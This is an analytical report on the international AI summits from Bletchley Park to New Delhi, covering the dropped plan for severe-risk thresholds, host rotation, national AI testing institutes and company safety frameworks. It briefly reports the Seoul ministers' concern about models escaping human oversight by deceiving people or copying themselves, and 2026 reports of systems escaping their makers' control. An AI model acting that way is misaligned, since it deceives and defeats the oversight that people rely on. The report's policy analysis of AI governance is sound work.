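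South Africa's G20 presidency in 2025 shows how little a host's interest in AI can achieve. Just before the Johannesburg summit, President Cyril Ramaphosa wrote with the leaders of Brazil and Spain that AI risked deepening inequality. Five of the summit's 195 promises were about AI, and most of those were unambitious and focused on Africa, according to Kirton. The US government did not attend. It then took over the presidency, and Trump chose technology, energy and the economy as the priorities for the Miami summit in mid-December 2026. Kirton expected AI to be on the agenda when France hosted the G7 at Evian in June 2026, because President Emmanuel Macron had agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to cooperate on it.

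### The AI summit texts side by side

The table compares the main texts from the four AI summits. For New Delhi, the row on severe risks describes a late draft.

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word in the summit's name | Safety | None | Action | Impact |
| Main themes | Risks of the most capable models | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Access, openness, work, sustainability, market concentration | Seven "pillars", including skills, science and access to computing |
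| Severe risks | Central | Weapons and loss of human control, in detail | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Plan for risk thresholds | None | Proposals due before Paris | Missing | Missing |
| Notable absences | None among the main AI powers | China attended but did not sign | United States and United Kingdom refused | None among the main AI powers |

The Seoul ministers devoted about 600 words, roughly 40% of their statement, to safety. They named two kinds of severe risk. A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. In the list of Paris priorities reproduced in HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, "safe" was one of seven adjectives in a single priority.

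Six days before the New Delhi summit opened, EU officials circulated a revised draft of the declaration (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). The draft does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". One of its seven sections, about 100 words long, covers secure and trusted AI, and the final declaration kept that section's opening sentence. TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) quotes the sentence and reports that governments stopped short of concrete commitments.

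Some agenda items other than severe risk are also worthwhile. In Paris, governments and companies set up an observatory on AI's energy use, led by the International Energy Agency, and a coalition of companies for sustainable AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The New Delhi draft lists a platform for sharing tools and tests for trustworthy AI, and a network of scientific institutions. But none of these projects continues the Seoul ministers' work on severe risk.

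France and India made opposite choices about signatures. Three days before the Paris summit, EU governments received a near-final version of its text, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The only change from the previous version was a small one to the title. France went ahead with its text, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. A British spokesperson told Reuters that Britain would join only initiatives that served its national interest. Both countries joined the G7's AI statement at Kananaskis four months later, so they evidently objected to the Paris text rather than to AI commitments in general.

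India got the United States, the United Kingdom and China to sign the same document, which neither South Korea nor France had managed. The declaration was expected on the Friday, but Fortune reports that it came out late on Saturday. To get their signatures, India settled for a text in which governments mostly "recognize" that things are important and "take note of" voluntary initiatives. The list of endorsers published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade also includes Iran and Myanmar, and a text that both the United States and Iran can accept is unlikely to require much of either country.

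Hosts also want a success to show at home. The Indian government's magazine, New India Samachar (2026), reported the declaration alongside a Guinness World Record for the 250,946 people who took a "Responsible AI Pledge" in 24 hours.

### What happened to the risk thresholds

The clearest case of a lost promise is the Seoul ministers' plan to define thresholds at which the risks from an AI model become severe. For example, a model might be considered too dangerous to release without extra safeguards if it makes someone with no training much more likely to succeed in producing a pathogen. Governments would need such a definition before they could agree on what a developer has to do when its model crosses the threshold.

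The ministers had named two kinds of severe risk and listed what an assessment might consider, including a model's abilities and weaknesses, its safeguards, and how people are likely to use or misuse it. They still had to agree on a risk level, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit in February 2025.

The British government, a co-host, announced this as the summit's main result. Its *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reported that 27 nations had "signed up to developing proposals" over the coming months. That was stronger than the ministers' own wording, which described a plan and an "ambition". MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China sent representatives to the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement. The plan therefore lacked one of the two countries whose companies mattered most.

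In their Paris statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, governments did not adopt or discuss thresholds, although they praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They did not report progress on the plan, ask for more time or explain why they had dropped it. The New Delhi draft doesn't mention thresholds either. India could have restored them in the eleven days before the final text came out, but that seems very unlikely in a declaration without concrete commitments.

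France and India left thresholds off their summit agendas, though both had promised to work on them by signing the Seoul ministers' statement.

Lack of time is a poor explanation for the absence of a draft threshold. France and India ran a working group on AI governance for seven months before the Paris summit. According to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, it included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. The group's job was to map the field and find points of consensus on subjects from technical standards to ethics guidelines. It also considered safety frameworks, so its members could have drafted a threshold if the hosts had asked for one.

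Even a more enthusiastic host might have failed to get agreement on thresholds. Researchers disagree about how to test for dangerous abilities, and a threshold agreed in 2024 might have looked foolish a year later. Trump also took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and his administration would not sign even the mild text that France offered. Thresholds agreed without the United States would have left out most of the leading developers. France may have dropped the plan because it preferred other subjects or because it saw no chance of agreement. The statement's omission of thresholds is consistent with either explanation, but if France had run out of time, the statement would probably have mentioned continuing the work.

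The scientific report that began at Bletchley Park had the same deadline and a better outcome. The ministers in Seoul looked forward to its final version, which came out in January 2025. The report had a chair, a writing team and 75 experts to oversee it, with support from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, so work on it could continue whatever the next host thought of it. Nobody had the equivalent job for thresholds. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because governments have to agree on a common threshold, while scientists can publish a report without such agreement. But governments could at least have appointed someone to write a proposal.

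At the Seoul summit, leading developers also agreed to do related work, promising to present their own risk management frameworks in Paris. A government could reasonably have decided to wait for these frameworks, but leaving companies to define severe risk was not the policy the ministers had announced.

### The case for changing hosts

Velasco and colleagues, writing before the Paris summit, saw benefits as well as drawbacks in letting each host choose its own agenda. It gives the host government a strong reason to make the summit succeed, because a president or prime minister will spend more time and political capital on national priorities than on work another host left unfinished. The loose arrangement also got the series started, because governments did not have to negotiate membership rules or pay for a secretariat first.

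Moving the summit around also brings in other countries. Three African governments, those of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, took part at Bletchley Park. The New Delhi endorsers include Botswana, Gambia, Morocco, Mozambique and Tanzania. Most countries have no company that could build a dangerous frontier model, so their governments would have little to do at a meeting only about restraining such companies. They have more reason to attend if the agenda includes computing power, skills and tools in local languages. They might also help with safety, for instance by reporting accidents or refusing to buy untested systems.

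Another defence, from Tallberg's theory, is that when the chair rotates, governments tolerate a host that favours its own interests because they will get their turn. The theory's main drawback to rotation is lost continuity. But the bargain over turns works poorly for the AI summits, which have no fixed order of hosts. Most of the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi text put up with other countries' priorities with no prospect of hosting a summit themselves.

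The strongest reason to worry about rotating hosts is that rotation helps some kinds of work and hinders others. A new host can add a project on energy use or skills within a year, and that project may do some good even if the next host ignores it. Work on risk thresholds is worth very little until it is finished, and finishing it requires the same few governments to continue through several summits. A series that starts afresh each time will tend to produce more of the short projects, and it will look productive because every summit ends with a new list of initiatives.

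The growing gaps between summits make this worse. Seoul came about six and a half months after Bletchley Park, Paris nearly nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. Geneva will follow 16 months after New Delhi. If a host drops a piece of work now, its supporters have to wait more than a year for another chance to revive it, and AI models change a lot in that time.

### Three ways to keep work going

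Velasco and colleagues propose several changes that would let the host keep control of much of its own summit. Three of these changes concern unfinished work.

One proposal is for the previous, current and next hosts to work together on a programme covering several years. The idea comes from the EU, where three successive presidencies share an 18-month programme. Countries within a region would bid to host, and the host would be chosen two years ahead so that it had time to join in.

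The EU's experience suggests that this would help only a little. *The rotating Presidency of the Council of the EU*, a study of presidency programmes from 1997 to 2017, found that some subjects stay on the agenda while others rise and fall, and that the presidency still largely shapes the agenda despite institutional changes. The arrangement might not have saved the thresholds either. Starting with Seoul, the three hosts would have been South Korea, France and India, and the French and Indian governments were the ones that left the plan out.

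The proposed small permanent team would work alongside the host's own staff, keeping records and supporting the organisers, and could grow if governments wanted it to. It could have sent the French organisers a list of what was due in Paris and published it, so that dropping an item required someone to explain why, though it could not have forced France to discuss thresholds. Such a team would be cheap, and the survival of the scientific report suggests that it helps to have staff whose job doesn't end with the summit. Governments might resist the idea because the current arrangement lets a host drop an awkward promise without anyone noticing.

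The most ambitious proposal is to split the summit into two tracks. A core group of countries with advanced AI industries or relevant rules would work with the leading companies on the risks and governance of the most capable models. A much wider group would discuss how AI can serve the public, on an agenda set by the host. Under this plan, France could have held its discussions on work and culture without taking time from discussions of thresholds. Officials from the core group would also meet between summits to check progress on earlier promises.

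This addresses the problem most directly, but choosing the members would be difficult. Velasco and colleagues list 16 possible members, including China, India and the United Arab Emirates but no country from Africa or Latin America, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all attended the Bletchley Park summit. Those countries might see the second track as compensation for being left out of the core group. The core group would also need both the United States and China, but China stayed out of the threshold plan and the United States rejected the Paris text. Separating the subjects would protect time for discussing thresholds, but it wouldn't make these two governments agree.

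The design also has a gap, because hosts would keep final authority over what their summit produces and could still leave the core group's work out of the declaration. Taking that authority away might make hosts less enthusiastic, and Velasco and colleagues regard their enthusiasm as one of the series' main strengths.

Some of the people who wrote the memo also had a stake in its subject. Henry de Zoete, one of its main authors, led the British government's work on the Bletchley Park summit, and two co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that might gain a seat in the core group. The proposals may still be right, but these ties are a reason to give some weight to the views of governments that prefer the broader agendas of Paris and New Delhi.

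### Geneva and the United Nations

The Geneva summit will show whether the series can return to unfinished work without any of these reforms. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028, both signed the Seoul ministers' statement, and either could cite its signature to put thresholds back on the agenda. The Swiss government has already named a delegate and a lead department. Since the next host is known, Switzerland and the Emirates could also plan together with India, much as Velasco and colleagues recommend.

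Switzerland meets the proposal's criterion of neutrality, which was meant to ensure that all the main AI powers would come. But only members of the core group would be able to bid to host, and Switzerland is not among the 16 countries and blocs suggested as members, so Geneva would probably not have been eligible. A host without a frontier developer of its own may nevertheless be well placed to draft a text on severe risks, since neither Washington nor Beijing would suspect it of protecting a domestic company.

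The Swiss hosts also face competition in their own city from the UN, which held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The forum grew out of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology. Every UN member can take part, and the UN has permanent staff who can carry work over from one meeting to the next. The Paris signatories had also called for a "global dialogue" on AI. According to Kirton, the UN and its telecommunications agency seek the leading role in governing AI on the grounds that only they represent all countries.

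A summit on access, skills and development adds less if the UN offers every government a place to discuss them. The Paris and New Delhi summits moved the series towards these subjects, on which the UN has the best claim to lead. The summits' advantage is that a host can invite a small group to discuss the most capable models without waiting for 193 governments. Velasco and colleagues recommended that the series keep that focus and coordinate its calendar with the UN, though they wrote before the UN dialogue had met.

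Switzerland could defend a narrower summit by arguing that countries left out of the core discussions have another forum in the UN meeting. But a host that wants many signatories has a reason to keep the summit broad. A record 90 countries signed in New Delhi, and a text with firm thresholds would almost certainly attract fewer.

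## What governments did after each AI summit

The plan for risk thresholds disappeared from the summit texts, but other things governments announced at the summits have lasted. Britain still tests new AI models before companies release them, a network of ten testing bodies still meets, and the scientific report that began at Bletchley Park has reached its second edition. Supporters of the summits usually cite results like these.

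How much credit a summit deserves for what a government did afterwards depends on whether the government promised the action there, whether it had already started on it, whether governments outside the summit did the same thing, and whether the action survived a change of leader. Survival helps distinguish a lasting change in what a state does from one leader's personal project, but it doesn't prove that the summit caused the change.

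### Britain's testing institute

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces Britain's AI Safety Institute to a Foundation Model Taskforce that the government announced in April 2023, at least six months before the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park. The government put about £100 million into the taskforce before the summit, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the institute in November.

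At first, according to Ritchie and colleagues, ministers wanted the taskforce to develop "sovereign capabilities" in AI and promote wider use of reliable models. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit. His government also turned the taskforce towards safety and chose Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur who had warned against a race to build more powerful AI, to lead it. The summit is a more plausible cause of this change than of the funding, because a government about to host a meeting on AI safety needed some experts on the subject.

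But the same alarm about AI probably led to both the summit and the new mission. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. They also met Sunak that month and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Without the summit, Britain would probably still have had a team working on AI safety. The team might have had more trouble getting access to unreleased models, since governments and developers agreed at Bletchley Park to work together on testing.

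The institute has outlasted Sunak and his successor, Keir Starmer, and is now called the AI Security Institute. Some of the summit's organisers helped it survive. Matt Clifford, who led preparations for Bletchley Park, later wrote an AI plan for the Labour government that maintained support for the institute's tests. Henry de Zoete, who led the government's work on the summit, is now one of the institute's two directors and signed de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

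The British institute's budget has also grown. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American institute's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British one. That would make the British budget about $80 million, or £62 million at $1.30 to the pound. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues gave Britain's funding as £100 million until 2030, or about £14 million a year over seven years, which is less than a quarter of that. Labour was already in office when they published the lower figure, so a party that had not hosted the summit must have added most of the money, which makes it hard to credit the increase to Bletchley Park.

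The institute still can't make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on developers' goodwill and that changing this would take a new law. For nearly three years goodwill was enough, and the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from the British until US agencies finished their own reviews.

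The British institute regained access to the models after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work. The testing agreement made at Bletchley Park had not stopped the White House from blocking access, and Britain could not enforce it. But the block shows that Britain was in fact testing the models, since the White House would have had little reason to block an institute without real access.

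### The American institute

The United States announced its own AI safety institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. President Joe Biden also issued an executive order that required developers of the most advanced models to report training runs and safety tests to the government. The order also covered discrimination, privacy and work. A document that broad takes months to prepare, so the summit probably influenced its date more than its contents. Britain may have had more influence on the institute than on the order. Araujo and colleagues write that the process leading up to Bletchley Park heavily influenced the British, American and Japanese institutes.

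President Donald Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025 but kept the institute, which was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its survival is quite a good result for something announced around a summit, given that the same administration refused to sign the Paris text.

The centre is less impressive as a testing body. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of the parent agency has been acting director since. The centre also stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing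 agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that the move could let politics influence the centre's findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more prominence and money.

The centre could use the money, since its budget is $10 million, the same as in 2024, although the models it tests have become far more capable. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously in June to establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and offered an amendment proposing $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

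Roll Call's account of the debate covers money and hiring limits but does not mention the AI summits. The centre now seems to depend on domestic supporters, including members of both parties and OpenAI. This partly fits Putnam's theory. A summit can help a domestic faction start an institution, but that faction then has to protect it from every later budget and president. The centre's history also resembles the FATF's experience with laws, since keeping a testing body in existence has proved much easier than giving it enough staff and independence.

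### The institutes that followed

The Seoul leaders promised only to support efforts already under way. The table shows how far those efforts had progressed, based on descriptions that Araujo and colleagues published five months later.

| Government | How the body began | Funding reported in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Taskforce in April 2023, institute in November | £100 million until 2030 |
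| United States | Institute announced in November 2023 | $10 million for 2024/2025 |
| Japan | Institute founded in February 2024 | Unclear |
| EU | AI Office launched in early 2024 to apply the AI Act | €46.5 million to set it up |
| Canada | Funding announced in April 2024 | C$50 million |
| Singapore | Research centre funded in 2022, given a new role in May 2024 | $37 million in 2022, later funding unclear |
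| France | Evaluation centre with more emphasis on innovation | Unclear |

At least five of the seven had started or secured funding before the Seoul summit, so on this point the leaders mostly promised to continue what they were doing. They may still have been responding to the Bletchley Park summit, or copying Britain directly. Araujo and colleagues note that governments used both summits to announce news about their institutes, which suggests that the summits at least gave officials a date to work towards.

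The British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office does, but it got them from a law that the EU had been working on since 2021, so the summits contributed less to the AI Office than to the other three bodies.

Canada's institute has survived too. Britain and Canada announced a partnership on the science of AI safety the day before the Seoul summit in 2024. They renewed it in October 2026 (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026), by which time both countries had new prime ministers. The two governments plan to share information on the most advanced models and work on common security standards. The timing of the first agreement suggests that the summit helped to get it signed, but two close allies that already share intelligence would very likely have cooperated anyway.

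### A network without "safety" in its name

The network of institutes is more likely to be a result of the Seoul summit. Leaders there signed a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science. Six months later, officials from ten governments met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). They wrote in its mission statement that they were "affirming and building on" the Seoul text, which is much better evidence of the summit's influence than timing alone.

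Membership also closely follows the list of countries that signed the Seoul leaders' text. Besides the EU, the members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ten countries signed that text. Another 18 had signed the Bletchley Declaration but stayed outside the leaders' text, although most of them joined the ministers' statement in Seoul. The shares that joined the network were

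Seoul leaders' countries: 8 ÷ 10 = 80%

other Bletchley Park countries: 1 ÷ 18 ≈ 6%

Germany and Italy were the only signatories of the leaders' text that did not join separately, and both belong to the EU, which did join. But the gap exaggerates the summit's influence, because the leaders' session brought together governments that already had institutes or were likely to want one.

China has no seat in the network, though it has similar bodies. One is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Yi Zeng, who co-led the paper *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025). Araujo and colleagues mention another, a Chinese network of safety organisations that seemed to have little government involvement. A country can evidently take an interest in testing AI without joining the summit's network, but its testers then have fewer occasions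 to compare methods with the others.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex reported the change in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The UK government, which became the network's coordinator, said the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name may also have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. If so, the concession was small, because the members were still working on how to test AI models.

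The institutes in the network have been slow to produce shared rules. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guide to good practice in July 2026, 20 months after the launch. The guide covers how independent testers should define what they are testing for, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep records. This work is useful but unglamorous, and a summit host probably wouldn't have done it alone. Inspect, the British institute's free testing framework, has perhaps spread common methods faster. Several other national institutes use it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

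Joint tests would be a bigger change in what states do, because one government could then rely partly on another's results. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh credit the United States with promoting the network and mention American cooperation on joint tests of frontier models. But in October 2026 Britain and Canada were still "exploring" coordinated evaluations under their own partnership.

The network also cannot bind its members. Canada's institute wrote an essay for it in favour of sharing as much information about tests as is safe. That same year, the American member stopped publishing its findings. Two months after the July meeting, the White House asked companies to withhold models from the network's coordinator.

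### The scientific report

The International AI Safety Report has the clearest link to a summit of anything in this section. At Bletchley Park, governments agreed to an international panel of advisers and a regular report on the state of the science. A team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had a draft ready for Seoul and a full edition in January 2025, and another edition followed in 2026. Sunak lost office weeks after the draft came out, so both full editions appeared under a British government that had not started the project.

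The UN General Assembly also created an independent scientific panel on AI with a similar job, which delivered its assessment in July 2026, according to Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026). If the UN would have done this without the summits, the effect of the Bletchley Park summit was to give governments such an assessment about a year and a half earlier, or more than two years earlier counting the draft. If the UN copied the idea from the summits, the effect was larger.

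This affects what governments have available to read. The support of 30 countries, the EU and the UN doesn't show that governments use it, because a government can nominate an expert and then ignore the findings. A budget paper, testing requirement or cabinet decision that relied on a particular finding would be good evidence, though we would still need to check whether officials had already made up their minds and added the citation afterwards.

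The report could also influence governments without being cited. A small ministry with no AI specialists may take its view of the risks from the summary. Chayes and Chayes would consider that a gain, since lack of expertise is one of their main explanations for why states break promises. Downs and colleagues would answer that better information does not make a government give up an advantage. The American and Chinese governments have had two editions of the report so far and have not agreed on a risk threshold.

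### Money announced in Paris and New Delhi

The later summits attracted far larger sums than the first two. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), a commentary by a researcher at the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), puts the investment pledges in New Delhi at roughly $250 billion, for infrastructure and partnerships. That is about 25,000 times the present annual budget of the American testing centre.

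A pledge total like this is weak evidence of any change in state behaviour. An investor that already plans to build a data centre in India has good reason to announce it at the summit, where the prime minister and the world's press are present. The summit didn't cause spending that a board or ministry had already approved, and a pledge total doesn't include approval dates.

At the nuclear summits, some governments also listed things they had already done, though this was a smaller problem there. Outsiders could still check the nuclear pledges within two years because they involved a specific quantity of uranium or a treaty, whereas a "partnership" is much harder to check. It is also early to judge the New Delhi pledges, because the summit was only in February 2026 and large data centres take years to build.

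DFRLab describes the practical results of the Paris summit as philanthropic commitments, which are state action only where a government adds its own money. The observatory on AI's energy use is closer to state action, because the International Energy Agency, which governments fund, agreed to lead it. The agency already had staff and energy data, so the observatory had a better chance of surviving than a new body would. But the agency might well have studied the subject without a summit, because it had these resources and its members were already concerned about electricity demand from data centres.

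The claims about Britain have a similar problem. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that an industry of AI testing firms and think tanks grew up around the British institute and the Bletchley Park summit, providing 12,500 jobs and adding more than £1 billion a year to the economy. They don't give figures for the same industry before November 2023 or for a comparable country that didn't host a summit. Companies everywhere have started using AI since then and need someone to check it, so much of this growth would probably have happened anyway.

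### Domestic law

A law would be the most convincing sign that a summit had changed a state, because it binds people and later governments have to go to some trouble to repeal it. The best evidence would be a law whose preamble or official explanation cited a summit commitment, along with earlier drafts that lacked the provision. The network's mission statement passes the first half of that test, but it creates no legal duties. (Some laws that build on company promises from Seoul are a separate matter.)

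Britain hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second. Just before the first, at Bletchley Park, Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Labour then promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, in its 2024 manifesto and again in its first programme for government. It had not introduced them by mid-2025, when Ritchie and colleagues were writing. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute still had no power to make companies hand over a model.

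Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing investment, especially from American companies. Peter Kyle had called for binding requirements while in opposition, but as technology secretary he had to deal with companies that outspent the British state on innovation. The summits may also have made delay easier, because a government with a famous institute and voluntary promises from developers can say it is already dealing with the problem. There is no direct evidence that British ministers reasoned this way, but if they did, it would be a negative summit effect.

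Most of the governments that passed rules had started before the summits. The EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021, and its parliament added requirements for general-purpose models in June 2023, five months before the Bletchley Park summit. China issued interim rules on generative AI services in July 2023. In 2025, after declining to sign either of the Seoul texts, it added rules on labelling AI-generated content and revised its national safety framework. These governments were regulating for their own reasons, and the declarations they signed added little.

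Signing also did not protect the rules from change. In 2026, the same year it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. The postponement broke no summit promise, because the summit texts had not required such duties, but it shows how little the summits had to do with one of the most important decisions on AI law that year.

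### Responses to the incidents of 2026

Governments moved faster when AI systems caused trouble. In September 2026, after alarming reports of systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. In early October the White House put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force that had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Within days the task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

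That is a firmer demand than anything in the summit texts the United States had signed. It may still prove weak, because by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the voluntary pact. But Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, which gives a rough idea of what he would have done without the incidents, a baseline that most summit promises lack.

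Other governments also acted without waiting for a summit. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened ministers from like-minded countries on 18 September to discuss AI safety. Three days later Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN General Assembly. At the same assembly, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. In late October the British finance ministry announced an AI spending package intended partly to protect the country from threats (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

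All this happened about seven or eight months after New Delhi and eight or nine months before Geneva, so no AI summit served as a deadline. Earlier summits could plausibly have helped Britain and Canada respond, because both already had institutes, officials who knew each other and an agreement to renew when the incidents came. It is less plausible that they helped the American response, since the White House gave the job to the intelligence chief and at first tried to keep new models from the British institute.

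### Who keeps the record

Finding out what governments did after each summit takes a lot of work because the summit series has no record of the promises made at it. *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* criticises the New Delhi declaration for not setting up a way to track voluntary commitments. In a July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues argue that the series' informal structure, changing agendas and ad hoc secretariat still limit its long-term effect on policy.

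The closest official source is the OECD's Policy Navigator, a database of national AI policies. Ministers of the Global Partnership on AI discussed expanding it (GPAI, 2026). Such a database can show that a country adopted a policy and roughly when, which helps show whether the policy was already under way before a summit. It isn't based on the summit texts, so someone would still have to match each policy to a promise. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), a civil-society group has also tracked what companies did about their Seoul pledges, but that tracking doesn't cover governments.

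After the New Delhi summit, Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 150 partner organisations, promised in *Building Momentum* to track "past and future commitments" from the AI summits and to state "exactly where we stand on implementation". In July 2026 it announced a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations can record what they are doing and what it has achieved. The hub "will begin to track" actions from international summits and will open to the public in spring 2027 (Partnership on AI, 2026), at most a few months before the Geneva summit and more than three years after the Bletchley Park summit.

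The hub depends on what organisations choose to report about themselves, much as the nuclear summits' progress reports did. It probably won't mention the threshold plan, because no government has a reason to submit a project it dropped. A tracker that starts from the summit texts would have to include the plan and mark it as abandoned. Partnership on AI plans a separate yearly assessment, which could correct for such omissions if its researchers go through the old declarations themselves. Some partners help fund the work, so it matters whether the assessors are free to criticise them.

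Neither product will show what a summit changed unless it also records what each government had planned beforehand. The evidence on past summits supports only rough judgements, which the table ranks from strongest to weakest.

| Action | Reason to credit a summit | Reason for doubt | Evidence of a summit effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments commissioned it at Bletchley Park | The UN later created a similar panel | Strong for its existence, weak for its influence on policy |
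| Network of testing institutes | Its founders cited the Seoul statement | Members were already interested and had begun to cooperate in pairs | Fairly strong |
| British institute | It turned to safety as Britain prepared for Bletchley Park | The taskforce and its money came first | Moderate for its mission, weak for its budget |
| American institute | Its announcement coincided with Bletchley Park, and Britain influenced its design | Biden was already preparing a broad order on AI | Moderate for its timing |
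| Institutes in Japan, Canada and Singapore | They followed the British model within months | Work or funding began before the Seoul promise | Weak to moderate |
| Paris energy observatory | Governments and companies launched it at the summit | The agency that leads it already worked on energy demand | Weak to moderate |
| New Delhi investment pledges | Investors announced them at the summit | They may have approved the projects earlier | Weak |
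| EU and Chinese rules on AI | Both governments signed at Bletchley Park | Both had started on their rules before it | Very weak |
| American demand for incident reports | None | It followed the incidents of 2026 and reversed Trump's earlier position | None |

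## Company pledges made at AI summits, and whether they became law

Most of what governments promised at the AI summits was vague, but in Seoul sixteen companies promised to publish a specific kind of document by a set date. Such a pledge gives a summit a second way to change what states do, because governments can later write into law a practice that companies adopted voluntarily. The EU and California now have rules on these documents, but how much the Seoul pledge influenced those rules is less clear.

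### What the companies promised

The companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. The law firm Freshfields reported in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* that each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's own policy for finding and managing severe risks from its most advanced models. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it, much like the thresholds that governments planned in Seoul and later dropped.

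The company promised not to develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. This was by far the most demanding part of the pledge, because giving up a profitable model costs a company much more than publishing a policy.

Parts of the pledge were not new. According to ITU, it includes testing by people who try to make a model misbehave, and protection for model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Nine of the 16 companies had already promised both to the White House in 2023.

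Four developers had agreed earlier, at Bletchley Park, to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet given the British institute that access nearly six months later. The institute eventually tested many models, but the Seoul pledge had the advantage of a deadline and a product that anyone could look for.

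### Who published a framework

Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research group that tests AI models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records new signatories as late as 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. The table, based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows what all 20 companies had published by December 2025.

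| | First 16 signatories | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | None |
| Framework by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (draft) | Magic, Nvidia |
| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The timing is good evidence that the deadline worked. Three companies published a framework in the eight months or so before the Seoul summit, and nine more did so between the summit and March 2025. METR (2025) counted twelve that March, and the count was still twelve in December. If companies had only been following a trend, a few more would probably have published after the deadline. But the companies that hadn't published by then may have been the least willing. The EU was also drafting its own rules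 in the months before Paris, which gave companies another reason to write a framework.

Of the 13 original signatories that had no framework before Seoul, seven published one:

7 ÷ 13 ≈ 54%

That is the upper limit of the summit's effect on them, because some might have published anyway. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, have not published frameworks. But they are a poor comparison group because both are Chinese, and Zhipu, a Chinese company that did sign, has not published one either.

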